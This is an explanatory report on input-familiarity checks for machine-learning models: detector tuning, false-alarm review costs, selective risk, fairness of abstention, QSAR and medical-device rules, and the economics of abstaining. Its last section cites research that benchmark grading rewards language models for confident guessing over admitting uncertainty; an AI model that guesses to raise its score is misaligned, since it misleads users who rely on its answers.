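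The data may also be confidential, such as patients' scans or a drug company's unpublished compounds. Sharing a compound's fingerprint reveals much of its structure. Even without the fingerprints, a competitor who submits a molecule and gets a Tanimoto distance of 0 learns that the training set contains that molecule or one with the same fingerprint. The owner can reduce this risk by running the check on its own computers and reporting only a verdict, but then users don't have the distance to help them judge borderline cases.

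Many checks have settings to tune, which usually requires the developer to collect examples of foreign inputs first. A computer can then search through the settings quickly. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, a study of how training affects detectors, followed the *OpenOOD* procedure and tried seven settings for ASH, eight for ODIN and 42 for GEN.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* tries to avoid this by learning from the inputs that arrive during use. Its detector sorts each batch into images that are probably familiar and images that are probably foreign, and keeps a running average of each group's features. This adds 0.02% to the arithmetic of a forward pass and takes up 40 kilobytes. The AUROC was 0.965 when half the images were foreign but 0.703 when a tenth were, because the detector then had too few foreign images to learn from. Starting with five evenly mixed batches and updating the averages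 more slowly raised the AUROC with a tenth foreign images to 0.962. With 1% foreign images, the AUROC was 0.892. But the five evenly mixed batches contain about 500 foreign images, which the developer still has to collect.

Retraining the model means redoing much of this work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. The standard version classified 76.2% of familiar images correctly, and the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.891. A newer training recipe raised the accuracy to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC to 0.743, so a developer who switched to the more accurate classifier could end up with a worse check. However, another recipe slightly improved both figures.

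The choice of detector explained 7% of the variation in AUROC, while the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%. The detector that worked best with the old network may therefore be a poor choice for the new one. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to select detectors on a limited budget, also describes the idea that a detector's benchmark results will hold in use as an assumption.

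Recomputing the stored features is easier than choosing the threshold again, testing it and documenting the result, which take people's time. The recomputation takes one forward pass over the training set, about 0.4% of the arithmetic of a training run that went through the data 90 times. Developers who continually update a model face this problem with every update. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), when such a model forgets what it learned earlier, its detector gets worse as a direct result.

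### False alarms

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1% lie outside the applicability domain. The check accepts 95% of the inputs inside the domain and flags 60% of those outside it. It then misses 4,000 outside inputs and raises 55,500 alarms, of which 49,500 (89%) are false. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 1,850 hours, about a year's work for one full-time employee.

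The result depends heavily on how common outside inputs are.

| Share of inputs outside | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Review time | Review time per outside input found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50,550 | 1.2% | 1,685 hours | 169 minutes |
| 1% | 55,500 | 11% | 1,850 hours | 18.5 minutes |
| 10% | 105,000 | 57% | 3,500 hours | 3.5 minutes |

The total review time hardly changes between the first two rows, because nearly all the alarms come from inputs inside the domain. A benchmark in which half the images are outside the domain is a poor guide to this workload. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are outside, the check would have to accept 99.4% of inside inputs and catch 60% of outside ones.

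Raising the threshold reduces the review work, but the check then misses more outside inputs. If the scores of inside and outside inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that accepts 99% of inside inputs would cut the review from 1,850 hours to about 440. A quarter of the alarms would be for outside inputs, but the check would catch only 33% of the outside inputs instead of 60%.

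These figures hold only if reviewers examine every alarm with equal care. With about eight false alarms for each correct one, reviewers soon expect the next one to be false. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 89% of the time. Hospital staff, who hear monitors sound all day, call this problem alarm fatigue. People respond more slowly, look less carefully or turn the alarm off. If hurried reviewers recognise only half of the 6,000 outside inputs among the alarms, the check and the reviewers together catch 30% of all outside inputs, a loss that the check's own test results would not show.

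Employers can measure how often reviewers miss inputs outside the model's domain by mixing some known examples into the queue. They can also sort the alarms by score, so that reviewers see the most unusual inputs while they are still attentive. Showing the nearest training examples next to each flagged input may speed up reviews, and cutting each review from two minutes to one would save 925 hours.

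### Error and coverage

A check can also be worth running because it stops wrong answers on familiar inputs. A developer can plot the error among answered inputs against coverage, the share of inputs answered, to see how many answers a user must give up for a given accuracy. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to Chow's "reject option" of 1970.

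*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ(x) be the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

coverage φ = E[g(x)], and selective risk R = E[ℓ(x)g(x)]/φ,

where E is the average over all inputs. With this loss, the selective risk is the share of the system's answers that are wrong.

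Suppose a developer has 1,000 inputs with known answers. The check sorts them from most to least familiar, and the developer divides them into five groups of 200. The model makes 4, 8, 16, 32 and 80 errors in the five groups.

| Coverage | Errors among answered inputs | Error rate among answered inputs | Error rate in the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 40% | 12 | 3.0% | 4% |
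| 60% | 28 | 4.7% | 8% |
| 80% | 60 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 100% | 140 | 14.0% | 40% |

The third column gives the height of the curve. At full coverage, this is the model's error rate without a check, which is 14% here. A useless score would produce a flat line at 14%, because rejecting inputs at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest. A perfect score would rank all 140 errors last, and the curve would stay at zero up to 86% coverage.

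A user who can tolerate a 5% error rate could let the model answer 60% of the inputs. Of the 400 rejected answers, 112 would have been wrong and 288 right. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to let the model answer a few more inputs. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% increases the overall error rate by less than three percentage points, but 16% of the additional answers are wrong.

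The left end of the curve is the least certain because it depends on few errors. With 4 errors in 200 inputs, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. The curves for two scores can also cross, so one score may be better for a user who needs 90% coverage and the other for a user who can accept 50%.

The developer chooses the coverage, which is the share of inputs to accept, and sets the threshold that gives this coverage on held-out data. If later inputs are less similar to the training data, the same threshold will reject more of them. In chemistry, a strict domain may exclude most of the compounds a company wants to assess.

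### What to do with a flagged input

When a system refuses to answer, the operator loses almost nothing, but the user goes without an answer. In the example with a million inputs, this would happen to 49,500 users with ordinary requests. Some systems can't refuse. A self-driving car still has to steer when the check flags its camera images, and slowing down for no reason can cause an accident. At 30 images a second, a check with a 5% false alarm rate would raise 1.5 false alarms a second on a familiar road, so the car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, which delays its response to real danger.

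Passing the input to a person takes time and wages. At 30 dollars an hour, the 1,850 hours would cost 55,500 dollars, or 9.25 dollars for each outside input found. The cost would be far higher if the reviewer had to be a radiologist or needed an hour for each case. Reviewers also make mistakes, and an input unlike the model's training data may be unfamiliar to them too. The designer must also decide whether the reviewer sees the model's answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of discrimination in decisions made with AI, models abstention as withholding the prediction. This keeps a doubtful answer from influencing the reviewer, but it also withholds the many correct answers among the false alarms.

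A simpler model takes little time and computing power to run. It may extrapolate better than the main model, as a straight line does for the heat released by longer hydrocarbons, but it may also be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of the false alarms and 80% of the outside inputs, while the simpler one is wrong on 20% and 40%. Switching models for all 55,500 flagged inputs would prevent 2,400 errors on the outside inputs but add 7,425 on the false alarms. Switching gives a better result if the false alarms are difficult for the main model too. If it were already wrong on 20% of them, switching would add no errors there and still prevent the 2,400.

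Collecting new data is usually the most expensive choice, but the benefit lasts. If each laboratory test costs 500 dollars, testing every flagged input would cost about 28 million dollars. The tool by Vallés-Pardo and colleagues reduces this expense by limiting tests to cases where the uncertain prediction could change the verdict on a chemical. Adding each measured compound to the training set lets a nearest-neighbour check accept similar compounds in future, but the model's predictions for them improve only after retraining.

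### Unequal losses

A check can reject some groups of people far more often than others. Suppose 90% of a clinic's familiar patients belong to one group and 10% to a second group that was rare in the training data. If the check rejects 3% of the first group and 23% of the second, its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%.

*Unequal Uncertainty* cites earlier studies in which abstention widened gaps in accuracy between groups, because models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in the training data. Abstention can even lower accuracy for the group that already had the worst results, when the model is confident about its wrong answers. Suppose a model would be right for 60 of 100 patients in a group but abstains on 50, including 35 it would have got right. Only 25 of its 50 remaining answers are right, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. Accuracy could fall in this way for patients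 with a collapsed lung but no chest drain if the network confidently calls their X-rays healthy.

Whether a higher rejection rate harms a group depends on what happens to the patients the check rejects. The group is worse off if the clinic refuses to help those patients or makes them wait for weeks, but if a specialist sees them promptly, they may get better care than the patients the check accepts.

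Abstention can also make fair treatment easier to achieve. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) that a classifier that must answer every input cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equalised odds. Equalised odds requires error rates to be the same across groups for people with the same true outcome. Researchers have since designed methods that balance abstentions between groups.

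Those methods usually compare only broad groups, such as men and women, and can miss a problem that affects older women from one region. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* reports that abstention based on confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups. It proposes that when a subgroup has too little data, the model should use evidence from the larger groups its members belong to instead of abstaining. This gives more people an answer, but the answer may be wrong if the subgroup differs from those larger groups.

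A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each group so that the check rejects 5% of each. This equalises the refusal rates but not the accuracy of the remaining answers, and the developer has to know which group each person belongs to. Each group also needs enough test data to set its threshold reliably. With only 40 test patients from a subgroup, a 5% false-alarm rate is two people, and one more rejection would raise the measured rate to 7.5%.

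## Who runs the check, who skips it, and the reasons given

Chemical regulators expect a domain check when a company submits a QSAR prediction instead of a laboratory test. Rules for other AI systems mostly concern overall performance, and developers decide whether their systems should check individual inputs.

### Rules for QSAR predictions

The OECD principles of 2004 list what a developer should provide with a QSAR model for regulatory use: a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the chemistry behind it. These principles apply to the model as a whole, but regulators later found that a valid model can still give predictions they can't accept. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore added four principles for individual predictions. The input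 must be correct, the substance must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose.

The developer describes the model's domain, the user reports how the substance relates to it, and the regulator's assessor checks both. The OECD doesn't prescribe a method for defining the domain, because several valid ones exist. The description only has to be detailed enough for the assessor to tell whether a substance is inside the domain. When software determines this automatically, the assessor should be able to verify the result independently.

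If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. The assessor may make an exception if, for example, nobody can test the substance in a laboratory but the regulator still needs a value. For a substance near the boundary, the assessor relies on other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances.

The applicability domain is especially important when a model predicts that a substance is harmless. Some models search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm. If such a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless, or it may contain a dangerous fragment on which the model has no data. Checking whether the model has data on all of the molecule's fragments helps tell these cases apart.

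The OECD notes that a narrower applicability domain generally improves a model's measured performance. A developer who reports 95% accuracy inside the domain should therefore also report how many substances fall outside it.

The 2024 second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a form for reporting results that combine several predictions. In Britain, the Committee on Mutagenicity, which advises the government, also recommends that a substance fall within the model's domain. Its *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* lists this as a general condition.

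### Out-of-domain impurities in medicines

Medicines contain traces of other chemicals left over from manufacturing, and some of these may damage DNA. ICH M7 is the guideline on such impurities from the International Council for Harmonisation, in which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. If a patient would take in no more than 1 milligram of an impurity a day, the company can begin with QSAR predictions instead of a laboratory test. It runs two models, one that applies rules written by experts and a statistical one trained on test results. If both predict that the impurity does not cause mutations, the company can put it in Class 5 and treat it as non-mutagenic without further genetic testing.

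*M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), in which the US Food and Drug Administration answers common questions about the guideline, states that a model should warn the user when it has too little information for a reliable prediction. If one of the two models gives an out-of-domain result, the company needs more evidence before it can use Class 5. An expert can compare the impurity with similar laboratory-tested compounds or look for parts of the molecule that could react with DNA. The company can also run another model of the same type, as long as the impurity is inside that model's domain.

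*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes such a review for the impurity cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine. The rule-based model flagged no concern, but the statistical model classed the compound as out of domain because of its phosphine group, a phosphorus atom bonded to three carbon atoms. The closely related compound triphenylphosphine had not caused mutations in a laboratory test with bacteria, so the reviewers put the impurity in Class 5.

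Out-of-domain results are common. Amberg and colleagues cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 in which 18% of the impurities had an out-of-domain result. When results were out of domain or otherwise unclear, companies used expert knowledge for 70% of the impurities, tested or controlled the impurity for 21%, ran an additional model for 6% and did nothing further for 3%.

The FDA reassures companies that a mutagenic structure is unlikely to give an out-of-domain result, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. Amberg and colleagues tested combinations of models on 15,886 compounds from private collections, 17% of which were mutagenic. About a quarter of the compounds were outside the domain of at least one model. Among these, mutagens were less common when the rule-based model gave a negative result than when it gave a positive or unclear one, so its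 negative results are still useful evidence. But of the compounds that were inside both models' domains and predicted negative by both, about 8% were mutagenic, so passing the check does not prove that a compound is safe either.

Many of the people who wrote the paper work for drug companies or firms that sell the models, although some work for regulators. The paper argues against treating every out-of-domain result as positive, because this would add unnecessary costs and delay new medicines. *Why Applicability Domain Matters in (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship (Q)SAR Models*, from the software company Instem, argues for caution because, without a good definition of the domain, users may take a negative prediction as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Instem also has a commercial interest, since it sells models with such definitions.

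### Rules for other AI systems

For AI medical devices, the FDA concentrates on evidence about the device as a whole, whereas for mutagenicity models it expects a check of whether each compound is inside the model's domain. A device can perform well on average and still give a doctor no warning about an unusual scan. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, and suggests that they plan how to monitor performance after sale. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use.

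The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must also tell the organisations that use the system about known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate. People who oversee the system must be able to notice anomalies and override its output. A domain check could help a provider meet these duties, but the Act does not require one.

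The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### How often developers leave it out

A rule in force since 2004 has not made the applicability domain a standard part of published quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models. Evangelista and Papa (2025) reviewed 86 QSAR models for predicting thyroid hormone disruption, taken from 30 papers published between 2010 and 2024. The developers of 32 models (37%) had not explicitly defined a domain. By contrast, developers had tested all but three of the models on compounds not used to build them, and they gave reasons for the three exceptions.

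Three papers account for 13 of the 32 models. Two of them, with two models each, dealt with small families of closely related industrial chemicals. One team trained its models on 22 polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and used them only to predict other PCBs, so a reader can guess the intended domain. The third paper presented nine models and compared their training compounds with collections of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs. The comparison shows roughly how well the models cover each collection, but it doesn't give a user a threshold for deciding whether a new compound falls within the domain.

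The count covers a single field, and most of these models come from academic papers rather than submissions to regulators. It also shows only whether developers defined a domain. Some users may ignore a defined domain, while others may build their own check where the developer provided none. They can do this because the developers generally made their training data available.

For medical AI, the counts cited here cover missing or unreported performance tests, not skipped applicability domain checks. *Deploying clinical machine learning?* (Lu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 130 FDA-approved AI devices. The manufacturers of 93 of them (72%) had not publicly reported a test at more than one site. The Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a later study of 903 devices. About half had reported clinical performance studies by the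 time of approval, and for a quarter the documents stated that no such studies had been done.

Testing a device at several hospitals shows whether it stays accurate in new places, while a domain check examines one patient's image. A manufacturer could do either without the other, so we can't infer from these figures how many devices include a check. The figures do suggest that many manufacturers would struggle to show that a check works, since images from other hospitals are an obvious way to test it.

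Lu and colleagues also interviewed seven people who had developed medical AI for use in hospitals: two machine-learning scientists, a software engineer, a project manager, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical researcher. The interviewers asked open questions, such as what the main challenges had been and what the participants would do differently. The resulting advice includes recording predictions, collecting reports of failures, running the old and new versions side by side for a while after an update, and expecting patients, equipment and medical practice to change. The paper credits only the radiologist for the last point.

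The advice on monitoring therefore concerns what happens to a system over months or years. It doesn't include checking whether the system suits each patient before a doctor sees the result. But seven people who had worked at the same centre can't represent the whole field, and one of them might have mentioned such a check if asked.

### Reasons for leaving it out

There is no report in the review or the interviews of anyone asking developers why they omitted a domain check. The likely reasons are inferred from what researchers say about their work in general.

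One reason for skipping the check is that there is no agreed method. Thyroid-model developers who defined a domain used leverage, Euclidean distance, Tanimoto similarity, conformal prediction and several other measures, sometimes in combination. A developer may have to defend the choice to a reviewer who prefers another method. The choice can also change which compounds fall outside the domain, as the earlier comparisons showed.

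But Evangelista and Papa found no universally accepted learning algorithm either, and no ideal way to divide data into training and test sets. Developers still chose both, because they couldn't build or test a model without them, whereas a model can produce predictions without a defined domain. The lack of a standard makes domains hard to compare, but it doesn't prevent developers from defining one, because the OECD accepts any method they describe in enough detail.

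A shortage of labels is a better reason for skipping the check in medicine than in chemistry. To find out how many wrong predictions a check catches, a developer needs cases with known answers. Lu and colleagues report that labelling medical data takes clinical experts, who often disagree, and that getting several to reach a consensus adds to the cost. Some answers also take years to arrive. Sybil, a system that Paragon Health Institute describes, predicts from one scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. If the patient stays healthy, nobody can fully confirm the prediction until the six years have passed.

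Developers can still run a check despite this difficulty. They can set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs using only those inputs, without labels. The developers of nearly all the thyroid models already had test compounds with measured values. They could have sorted these by distance from the training set and compared the errors of the nearest and farthest without new experiments.

Publication habits probably explain more of the omissions. According to Lu and colleagues, machine-learning researchers have often focused on getting the best benchmark performance, while medical researchers have tried to show that a method is useful in practice. A domain check does not improve a benchmark score if the rules require an answer to every test input.

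Choosing test data at random also hides the problem that a check is meant to solve. Evangelista and Papa counted 63 cases in which developers split their data this way. Randomly chosen test compounds usually resemble the training data, so excluding the few outside the domain would hardly change the reported accuracy. Accuracy may be much lower for a user whose compounds come from elsewhere.

Almost all the developers reported a test on held-out data, presumably because reviewers and readers expect one. Developers could usually supply an applicability domain too if journals asked for it. Some might define the domain so widely that it excludes nothing, so journals would also have to ask for the model's errors inside and outside it.

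In chemistry, the effort of running the calculation is a weak reason to skip it, but the effort of dealing with rejected inputs is a stronger reason to skip the follow-up. Lu and colleagues warn of a further problem in hospitals, where doctors come to rely on a system's output and may wait for a result that will never arrive, believing it is still in the queue. They found no standard way to report that a prediction is missing. A check that withholds a prediction without telling the doctor could therefore delay treatment. A message saying that the prediction was withheld would avoid this, but the hospital's other software has to be able to display it.

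### The belief that modern models extrapolate

Some developers think a domain check is unnecessary because a good enough model will cope with unfamiliar inputs. The drug-discovery company Variational AI argues this in *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*. The company sells access to its own model, Enki, and would benefit if chemists trusted predictions for molecules far from existing data.

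Its evidence on molecules nevertheless supports using a check. The company predicted how strongly molecules inhibit 37 kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs target, and tested its models on molecules with different core structures from the training molecules. For nearest-neighbour models, a random forest and Enki, the error rose with the Tanimoto distance to the nearest training molecule. Each of several other distance measures gave a similar result for the random forest.

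The models predicted the logarithm of the IC50, the concentration of a molecule that halves the protein's activity. The table converts three levels of mean squared error into more familiar terms. The last column shows the range within one typical error of a predicted IC50 of 100 nanomolar.

| Mean squared error | Typical error in IC50 | Range around a predicted 100 nanomolar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 3-fold | 32 to 316 |
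| 1.0 | 10-fold | 10 to 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 26-fold | 4 to 2,600 |

Judging by a public database, an error of 0.25 is about as good as repeating the measurement in a different laboratory. Variational AI argues that a chemist can tell a potent molecule from an inactive one even with an error of 2.0. That is true if the two differ in potency by a factor of several thousand, but many comparisons are between molecules with closer potencies. If the errors are normally distributed, about a third of the true values will fall outside the range in the table.

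The company then shows how much a strict domain would exclude. Such a domain might include only molecules within a Tanimoto distance of 0.4 or 0.6 of a training molecule. To represent drug-like molecules in general, the company took random compounds that researchers had tested on proteins other than kinases and measured how far each was from the nearest compound tested on particular kinases. One of these kinases was EGFR, a common target of lung cancer drugs, for which the company had 77,552 tested compounds. It reports that the "vast majority" of the random compounds were more than 0.6 away, but doesn't give a percentage.

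The sample consists of compounds that other researchers chose for other purposes, so the gap is probably somewhat smaller for the molecules a kinase researcher would consider. Even so, a company that looks only near known molecules will miss most of the others it could make.

Whether this is a reason to drop the check depends on what happens after the prediction. When a regulator accepts a prediction instead of a test, an error may go unnoticed until somebody is harmed. A drug company that uses a model to choose 100 molecules for testing will soon find out which predictions were wrong, and a few successes may pay for all the failures, so it may reasonably accept molecules with large expected errors. The company can still use the distance to estimate how many of its chosen molecules are likely to fail.

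Variational AI supports its claim about ordinary machine learning with photographs from ImageNet. It measured the straight-line distance between the pixel values of pictures of Persian cats and electric fans. Two pictures of cats were typically as far apart as a cat and a fan, and the closest pairs merely had light and dark areas in the same places. The image network ResNeXt still classified 80.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the probability it gave to the right class was unrelated to the picture's pixel distance from the nearest training picture. The company concludes that such networks have no applicability domain in pixel space.

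That conclusion is correct but has little bearing on domain checks, because pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance, as the striped images showed earlier. The company compared molecules by their fingerprints, and the fair equivalent for photographs is to compare the features a trained network extracts from them.

Kazanskii and Kasianov found that distance between features does help to predict errors. The ResNeXt test also used pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, so it couldn't show what happens with unfamiliar ones, such as the brightened photographs that lowered the accuracy of the network Guérin and colleagues tested.

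The company also points out that a pretrained image network can learn a new class from very few pictures. One such network reached 84.6% accuracy on new ImageNet classes with ten examples of each and 63.6% with one, so its features are useful beyond its original classes. But somebody had to notice that a class was new before supplying labelled examples, and a domain check can help them notice.

Elton (2020), a researcher in medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health, takes the opposite view in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*. Elton argues that neural networks fit a flexible function that passes smoothly between nearby training examples, rather than discovering general rules. In one example, a network trained on noisy points from a parabola follows the curve closely where it has data, but can't continue it beyond the last point because it hasn't learned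 that y grows with the square of x.

Elton also gives a medical example. Radiologists find the first lumbar vertebra by working down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. Elton's networks for this task often failed on unusual scans, which suggests they used a cruder rule, such as detecting a bright object just above the kidneys. That rule would work on most patients but fail on one whose kidneys lie unusually low.

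Elton therefore wants AI systems to have a "warning light" that comes on when an input lies outside the training distribution. It would be based on the chemists' domain methods and on anomaly detection. The system would still give its answer, with an explanation and an estimate of the uncertainty of both. This is less strict than the OECD's approach, under which an assessor normally disregards an out-of-domain prediction. A doctor could still use an answer that looks right.

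Elton goes too far when he writes that networks have "no hope" of extrapolating. The network Guérin and colleagues tested still labelled many brightened photographs correctly, and image classifiers routinely do well on images outside the convex hull of their training data. But a domain check is still useful if errors are more frequent on the inputs it flags, even when the network gets many of those inputs right. A developer can measure whether errors are more frequent there, and they would be on Variational AI's own molecules.

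The disagreement is partly about how domains will change. Variational AI expects them to widen as models improve and data accumulate, and promises evidence in a later post. With a wider domain, the check would reject fewer inputs, but users would still need to know where the domain ended.

### A voluntary check for medical images

In 2026 Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, proposed a warning indicator for medical scans called Digital Similarity Analysis. The institute presents it as an alternative to new government mandates.

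Paragon starts from the premise that a device can fail for a patient whose demographic group is well represented in the training data. Even if the data include men and women of every age and ethnic group, the device may fail on an unusual scan if the training scans all look much alike. A device can also work for a patient whose group is poorly represented. The ethicists Vandersluis and Savulescu suggested using AI only for groups on which it works well, so that doctors would not use a breast cancer system trained on women for male patients. Paragon objects that this could deny the system to people for whom it would have worked, and favors comparing individual scans instead.

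The check would work as follows.

1. Before using the device, the hospital sends the patient's scan to a secure system, which the manufacturer or an outside company runs. The hospital never sees the training data.
2. A program compares the scan with the images that the manufacturer used to train and test the device. It considers how similar the scan is to each collection as a whole, how many training images closely resemble it, and how similar it is to the closest test image.
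3. The program combines these measures into one score, in which the test images count for more than the training images.
4. If the scan is an outlier, the doctor can decide not to use the device, ask for other evidence to confirm its result, or use the result with less confidence.

Paragon argues that the check would cost a hospital less than hiring experts to certify each device, which matters most to small rural hospitals. It also says doctors are unlikely to read a description of the training data for every patient, because they often neglect drug labels. It argues that manufacturers would take part because the check could reassure buyers without revealing confidential images. Paragon adds that the tool wouldn't need FDA approval, but that is its own reading of the rules.

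The proposal gives the test images more weight because the manufacturer used them to confirm that the device works. This makes sense only if the device read those images correctly. Suppose it misread 12 of 1,000 test scans, all from patients with the same rare condition. A scan from a new patient with that condition would closely resemble those 12 and get a reassuring score. Including the device's errors on the test images in the score would fix this, and the manufacturer already has a record of those errors.

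The choice of comparison methods is harder to fix. To protect trade secrets, the program would use general methods that compare features such as brightness, contrast and the position of distinctive points, rather than the device's own features. These methods should readily detect a scan from a different machine, which Paragon counts as an advantage. But some differences between machines don't affect the diagnosis, and some medically important differences barely change the picture. Gutbrod and colleagues' winning score had this problem and did much worse when only the cell type changed. The program might also miss a collapsed lung without a chest drain.

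Nobody has yet set the thresholds, and Paragon Health Institute acknowledges that this will take experiments. It suggests a pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million people at 1,380 facilities across the United States and so has scans from many kinds of patient and machine. The pilot would need to compare how often the device misreads scans the check flags with how often it misreads scans the check accepts. If the device misread 10% of each group, the check would give doctors more work without making patients safer.

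## Why a model without the check can win in competition

A check that works well can still put its developer at a disadvantage. When a system gives no answer, it avoids some errors but also loses answers that would have been right, and many benchmarks count only the right answers.

Suppose two companies sell the same model, but only the second adds a domain check. A buyer tests both products on 1,000 inputs, 800 inside the model's applicability domain and 200 outside it. The model is right on 95% of the inside inputs and 60% of the outside ones. Product A, which has no check, answers everything. Product B abstains on the inputs its check flags, which are 40 inside inputs and 170 outside ones. Assume that the flagged inputs are no harder than the unflagged ones in the same group.

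| Inputs | A: right / wrong | B: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 800 inside | 760 / 40 | 722 / 38 / 40 |
| 200 outside | 120 / 80 | 18 / 12 / 170 |
| All 1,000 | 880 / 120 | 740 / 50 / 210 |

A answers 88% of all inputs correctly, compared with 74% for B. But when B does answer, it is right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88% for A, so each company can truthfully advertise the figure that favors its model.

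If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −c, A scores 880 − 120c and B scores 740 − 50c. B has 140 fewer right answers and 70 fewer errors, so it wins only if c is greater than 2. If each abstention instead scores −r, perhaps because a person has to review the input, B's score falls by 210r and it wins only if c exceeds 2 + 3r. With r at 0.5, the penalty for an error would have to be more than 3.5 points for B to win.

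B's check is good because it catches 85% of the outside inputs with a 5% false-alarm rate. Many of the image detectors described earlier catch less than half at the same false-alarm rate. A check that caught 40% would give up 86 right answers to avoid 34 errors, so c would have to exceed 2.5 for the check to be worthwhile.

### Chow's rule

The same break-even point follows from a rule for single inputs. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns 0. The system should therefore answer when

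p > c/(1 + c).

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two of Chow's papers, one from 1957 on machines that recognise characters and one from 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its usual form, where the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection. The system should reject an input if no class has a probability above 1 − d. In the scoring used here, an abstention earns 1 point less than a right answer, and an error earns 1 + c points less. Dividing the first difference by the second gives d = 1/(1 + c), so the threshold 1 − d is again c/(1 + c).

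B's check flags 210 inputs, and the model would have answered two thirds of them correctly (140, with 38 inside the domain and 102 outside). The threshold c/(1 + c) equals two thirds when c is 2. If each abstention carries a penalty of r, the threshold falls to (c − r)/(1 + c), which equals two thirds when c is 2 + 3r. Both values of c match the earlier results.

False alarms also reduce the value of a check. Under the rule, declining an outside input, where p is 0.6, improves the score when c exceeds 1.5, but declining an inside input, where p is 0.95, improves it only when c exceeds 19. When c is between 1.5 and 2, a perfect check would improve the score, but B's check lowers it because it also rejects 40 inside inputs.

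A system can follow the rule without knowing p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it only matters whether the probability exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A domain check can therefore be useful even if it only sorts inputs into two groups, as long as the model's accuracy is above the threshold in one group and below it in the other.

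### Who pays for the errors

If c is 5, A scores 280 and B scores 490, so B is better when we count everybody's gains and losses. But the company that deploys the model may not bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose the company gets the full value of each right answer but pays only 30% of the cost of each error, while customers or others pay the rest. An error then costs the company 1.5 instead of 5.

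| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the company | 700 | 665 |
| Loss to other people | 420 | 175 |
| Overall | 280 | 490 |

The company prefers A by 35 points, although A is worse overall by 210. It would prefer B only if it paid more than 40% of the error costs, because 40% of 5 is 2. Its preference depends on its share of the error costs relative to its share of the benefits, so a company that captured only half the value of a right answer would prefer B once it paid more than 20% of the error costs.

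If c is below 2, A is the better choice overall, so its success in the market does not indicate a problem. c may be below 2 for a drug company that uses predictions only to choose molecules for testing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A benchmark that gives a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise sets c to 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary language models under such a rule. One admits when it is uncertain and never states a falsehood. The other knows the same things but guesses whenever it is uncertain. The guessing model scores higher because some of its guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points. The paper also proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer, because some answer has a chance of earning the point and an abstention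 has none.

They then looked at how ten widely used benchmarks grade "I don't know". Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a false statement. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so even a model with no relevant information scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

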